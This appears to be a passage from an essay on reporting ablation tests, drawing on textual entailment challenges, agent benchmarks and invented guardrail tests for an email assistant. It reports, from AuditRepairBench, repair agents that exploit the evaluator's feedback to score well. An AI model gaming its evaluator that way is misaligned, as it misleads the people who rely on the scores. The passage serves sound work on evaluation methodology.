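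Many of the other effects are too small to interpret. The test set had 600 pairs of texts and claims, so a single pair is worth 0.17 points. ACL lists 20 WordNet tests, one more than the organizers' summary, and in 12 of them the number of correct yes-or-no answers changed by three or fewer. A change that small can't be significant under McNemar's test, however many individual answers changed in each direction. Five of the six tests in which WordNet appeared to hurt are in this group, so the evidence that it hurt any system is much weaker than a count of pluses and minuses suggests.

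One team's result depends on the scoring rule. Removing WordNet lowered its system's score by 0.34 points (two pairs) when the organizers counted only yes and no, but raised it by 0.17 points (one pair) when the system also had to distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one.

One of the zeros is also misleading. A team removed WordNet, then another resource called FrameNet, then both, and accuracy never changed. But the complete system's accuracy was exactly 50% on a test in which half the claims followed from their texts, so it did no better than guessing. Removing a resource would not be expected to lower accuracy that is already at chance, so these results don't show whether either resource matters, even as a backup for the other. Readers can discover this only by looking up the system's score in the main results, so an ablation table should always include the complete system's score.

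### A result sheet from 2010

NIST's *6TH TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2010* (2010) gives the rules for the next round. Each team could enter up to three runs in the main task. Teams submitted ablation results through a separate online form, and every ablation had to start from a run the team had entered. They also had to describe what they had removed and any other changes the removal required. Teams with too many parts to test individually had to choose at least three, picking those they expected to matter most.

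The requirement to start from an entered run is particularly useful because it ties each ablation to a system with a known place in the ranking and prevents a team from ablating a weaker system that makes a favorite part look good.

The task had also changed, and systems now had to find every sentence that supports a claim among candidate sentences from news articles. Precision is the share of a system's chosen sentences that support the claim, and recall is the share of all supporting sentences that it finds. The F-score combines the two and is low if either is low. The figures below are a Peking University team's results from NIST's *RTE Track Ablation Tests (Main Task)*.

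| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F-score | Impact on F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run, PKUTM2 | 68.57 | 36.93 | 48.01 | |
| Without coreference | 70.14 | 36.30 | 47.84 | 0.17 |
| Without VerbOcean | 69.28 | 35.56 | 46.99 | 1.02 |
| Without name recognition | 80.39 | 21.69 | 34.17 | 13.84 |

Coreference is the step that works out which words refer to the same person or thing, and VerbOcean is a database of relations between verbs. The impact is the base run's score minus the ablation run's score, so a positive number means the removed part helped. For attack success rates, where lower is better, the same subtraction would give a useful guardrail a negative number, so safety tests that use this format need to state whether a positive or negative impact is good.

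The sheet also gives the impact on precision and recall, which is more informative for a developer than the F-score. Since the test set contained 945 supporting sentences, the underlying counts can be worked out. The base run found 349 of them and also picked 160 wrong sentences. Without name recognition, it found 205 and picked 50 wrong ones, so name recognition contributed 144 right answers and 110 wrong ones. Coreference contributed 6 right answers and 14 wrong ones. This raises the F-score slightly, but a user who has to check every answer by hand might prefer to do without coreference.

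The base run had the highest F-score of all 48 runs that year. The main results in *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues) also include a run called PKUTM1 from the same team. It has the same precision, recall and F-score as the ablation run without coreference. The team almost certainly used the same system as both a competition entry and an ablation.

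That system came second as an entry. Its ranking was fair because the team submitted it under the same rules and three-run limit as everyone else. The run without VerbOcean would have come fifth, but it has no rank because the team never entered it. Whether a system belongs in a ranking depends on what its makers submitted it for, so one of two identical systems can be ranked and the other left out.

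Evaluations of speech recognition and machine translation often use a related arrangement. Each team names one run as its primary run and may submit others as contrastive runs, which organizers report but leave out of the main comparison. If a team has to choose before it sees any scores, it can't later pick a run that scored best by luck. The 2010 entailment results, by contrast, highlight each team's best-scoring run. A contrastive run isn't necessarily an ablation, since it may differ from the primary run in many ways.

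### Removing a part and adding one

In 2010, the organizers extended the tests from knowledge resources to tools, such as parsers and programs that recognize names. They also began letting teams add one resource that they had left out of their entry because it lowered the score during development, and report the effect. Bentivogli and colleagues count these results as ablation tests but point out that the system tested is not the one that competed.

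In all four tests in ACL's *RTE6* where a team removed Wikipedia from a system that used it, the F-score fell, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points. Both harmful results come from one team that added Wikipedia to a system designed without it. That team lost 23.9 points when it added all the rules it had extracted from Wikipedia and 3.6 points when it added only the more probable ones. Combining the two kinds of test in one summary makes Wikipedia look much less predictable than the individual results do, because the summary shows a benefit in four of six tests and an average harm of 13.8 points in the other two.

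So every team that had chosen to use Wikipedia benefited from it, partly because teams keep the resources that work for them and drop the rest. This doesn't mean that Wikipedia would help every system. But a developer who saw only the summary would wrongly conclude that Wikipedia had badly hurt some of the systems in the competition. For the same reason, ablation tables for guardrails should separate removals from additions.

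The organizers kept the requirement in the following round. According to *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, ten of the 13 teams submitted 31 tests, and the other three couldn't remove anything because of how they had built their systems. The rules allowed this if a team declared it. Makers of agents could reasonably use the same exemption for a model's safety training, which can't be switched off, but a company shouldn't be able to avoid an awkward test just by building guardrails that nobody can separate.

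The results also remained hard to compare across teams. In ACL's *RTE7*, removing name recognition lowered one system's score by 8.0 points and raised another's by 8.3. Averaging the two would suggest that name recognition has almost no effect. The organizers repeated their warning about comparability in both later rounds and suggested studying how the successful systems used each resource. This is good advice for safety researchers too, because keeping ablations out of system rankings doesn't help much if readers then use them to rank components.

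### What belongs to a ranked entry

Designers of agent benchmarks have to decide how much of the software around a model counts as part of the entry. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026), which tests agents that work with files, calendars, messages and other tools, assigns each score to a declared configuration. That configuration includes the model, its prompts, tools and safety filters, the harness (which Xiao calls the runtime) and the rules for running and scoring the test.

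Under this definition, an agent without its safety filter is a different configuration from the same agent with it. This keeps people from confusing the two, but deciding whether to rank both also requires a label on each entry that states its purpose.

Xiao recommends the labels "zero-shot", "tuned" and "benchmark-exposed" for a different purpose, to show how much an entry's makers have adapted it to the test. Xiao also says that if maintainers correct a scoring program in a way that changes its meaning, they should state whether they have withdrawn the older entries, rerun them or marked them "diagnostic-only". This last label would also suit ablated variants, because their scores are worth keeping but unsuitable for ranking.

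The benchmark also records whether each test ran properly. Of the 68 entries on the main leaderboard, 45 ran cleanly the first time, 14 did so only after a rerun, and nine contain failures such as an interrupted run. Counting only the first group would remove four of the top 15 entries. Ablation tables need the same information because crashes can distort their results too.

To find out how much the harness matters, Xiao ran four models in three harnesses on the same 68 tasks, with three attempts per task. The scores below are out of 100 and combine correctness, the way the agent worked, safety and efficiency.

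| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 64.1 | 60.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.3 | 67.4 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.9 | 59.6 | 64.2 |

Qwen3.6 Plus comes second in two harnesses and last in the third. No harness is best for every model, so a table that listed only models or only harnesses would hide important differences between combinations of the two.

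Some of the variation may be due to chance. The largest gap in reliability is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which succeeded in all three attempts on 24 tasks with NanoClaw and on 11 with IronClaw. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, but it is the largest of 12 possible comparisons between harnesses, so it is more likely to have arisen by chance than if it were the only comparison.

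Xiao rightly doesn't call this experiment an ablation. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tool descriptions, safety layers and much else, so nobody can attribute a gap between them to any one difference.

Scores also vary between versions of the same harness. Across four releases of OpenClaw between March and June 2026, one model's score varied by up to 5.2 points, while the largest gap between models within a single release was about 4.1 points. If a team compared a variant with an old score of its full system, harness updates could therefore easily affect the difference more than the guardrail did.

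The same reasoning applies when a company supplies its own harness. Suppose an agent scores 60% in the benchmark's common harness and 95% in one with memory features that the company designed for its model. Both scores may be correct, but the 60% is the fair one to compare with competitors who used the common harness, since the 95% measures the model together with the company's harness. Publishing only the higher score would credit the model with gains from the memory features. Readers can see the gap if both scores are published, although they would need an ablation to learn which feature is responsible for it.

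A study can also leave a configuration out of its main comparison without hiding it. The PACE paper, for instance, excludes a diagnostic reference from the competitors in its main results table. Such a reference can help readers interpret the other rows, but it shouldn't take the place of a real competitor.

### Changing the scorer instead of the entrant

Some benchmarks publish a second leaderboard after removing something from the scoring method. This resembles an ablation and uses the same vocabulary, but has a different purpose. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of experiment, which makes the difference easy to see.

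An agent that repairs software usually writes several possible repairs and then selects one to submit, which an evaluator scores. Some agents use information from the evaluator while selecting, such as its comments on each candidate. These agents may do well mainly because they have learned what that particular evaluator scores highly.

Hu and colleagues ranked 60 agents twice, changing only the evaluator. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.74 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so about 13% of agent pairs switched order. Seven agents were involved in changes to the top three.

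The researchers then hid the evaluator's information from each of those seven agents while it selected a repair, but did not change the final evaluator. This reduced the movement between the rankings by 3.2 to 4.5 positions for four of the agents and by at most 1.1 for the other three. Evidently, the first four had been relying on the evaluator, and the other three had moved for other reasons.

This experiment is an ablation of the entrants, and it includes a control that studies of guardrails could copy. Across the study, blocking the information that the analysis had identified reduced the movement by 55–74%, but blocking randomly chosen information reduced it by no more than 7%. This shows that not just any interference with an agent would have had the same effect. A researcher who removes a guardrail could also remove a part that should be unrelated to safety, to check that the attack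 success rate doesn't change.

The second experiment changes the scoring method. The benchmark's leaderboard scores agents on how often blocking the evaluator's information changes the repair they select. To judge whether an intervention blocked that information, the scoring method combines four detection techniques with two other inputs: how much of the agent's selection process the benchmark can observe, and the type of evaluator. Critics might suspect that these two inputs give the method a shortcut to the answer, so the researchers also published a stricter leaderboard without them. Its correlation with the main leaderboard is 0.97, which means the two put about 98.5% of pairs of agents in the same order.

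This is good evidence that the two extra inputs don't determine the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because both versions use the same four detection techniques and would share their errors.

The stricter leaderboard is still a ranking because it applies one rule to the same recorded behavior of the same agents. Blocking an agent's access to the evaluator creates a new agent, whose score belongs in an ablation table unless somebody enters that agent in the ranking. For the email assistant, the equivalent of a stricter leaderboard would be replacing a judge that reads transcripts with one that inspects the mailbox. Every assistant's attack success rate might change, and a second complete ranking would show whether the order depends on the judge. By contrast, switching off one assistant's action check changes only that assistant's score.

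### A template for an unranked result

The entailment organizers' forms are a good model for reporting an ablation of a safety system, because they list the base run, the removed part and any other change for each result. Results for agents also need configuration details, a measure of uncertainty and the effect on legitimate work. The example below reuses the earlier invented test of the email assistant's action check and adds invented figures for ordinary tasks.

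| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many attacks does the action check stop that the other protections miss? |
| Base system | Assistant A, full system, as entered in the ranking |
| Part altered | Action check |
| How | The harness skips the check and runs every call that passes the permission check |
| Cases | 200 attacks and 100 ordinary tasks, the same in both arms, one run each |
| Model and harness | The same versions in both arms, with the arms alternating case by case |
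| Attack success rate | 5% with the check, 10% without |
| Paired difference | +5 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.6) |
| Change in utility | From 80% to 86%, or +6 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 12.1) |
| Variants tried | Two, both reported; the team named this comparison as the main one in advance |
| Label | Ablation result, not ranked |

The entry under "How" has to include what happens to the calls the check used to handle. The number of variants should include any the team abandoned. The interval for utility just includes zero, so the team can't be confident that the check interferes with legitimate work, although that is the more likely explanation.

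Now suppose that a website collects every available score for this assistant and a competitor:

| Rank | System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant A without its input filter | 3% |
| 2 | Assistant A | 5% |
| 3 | Assistant B | 8% |
| 4 | Assistant A without its action check | 10% |

All four numbers in the table are correct, but Assistant A's makers tested the version without its input filter on a different and easier set of 200 attacks, which they had used during development. This makes the assistant look safer without the filter, but the full system's attack success rate on those attacks was only 1%.

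The corrected version has two tables. The first contains the two systems that their makers entered, with results from the same cases:

| Rank | System | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant A | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | Assistant B | 8% | 84% |

The second compares each variant with the full system on the cases they had in common. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

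| Variant | Attacks | Full system | Variant | Change in attack success | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A without its action check (ablation, not ranked) | 200 from the ranking | 5% | 10% | +5 (1.4 to 8.6) | +6 (−0.1 to 12.1) |
| Assistant A without its input filter (ablation, not ranked) | 200 from development | 1% | 3% | +2 (−0.4 to 4.4) | +2 (−1.9 to 5.9) |

The variant that came first in the website's list now turns out to be slightly worse than the full system, if it differs at all. Each variant's name includes the label because people and programs that collect scores tend to copy single rows without the headings and notes.
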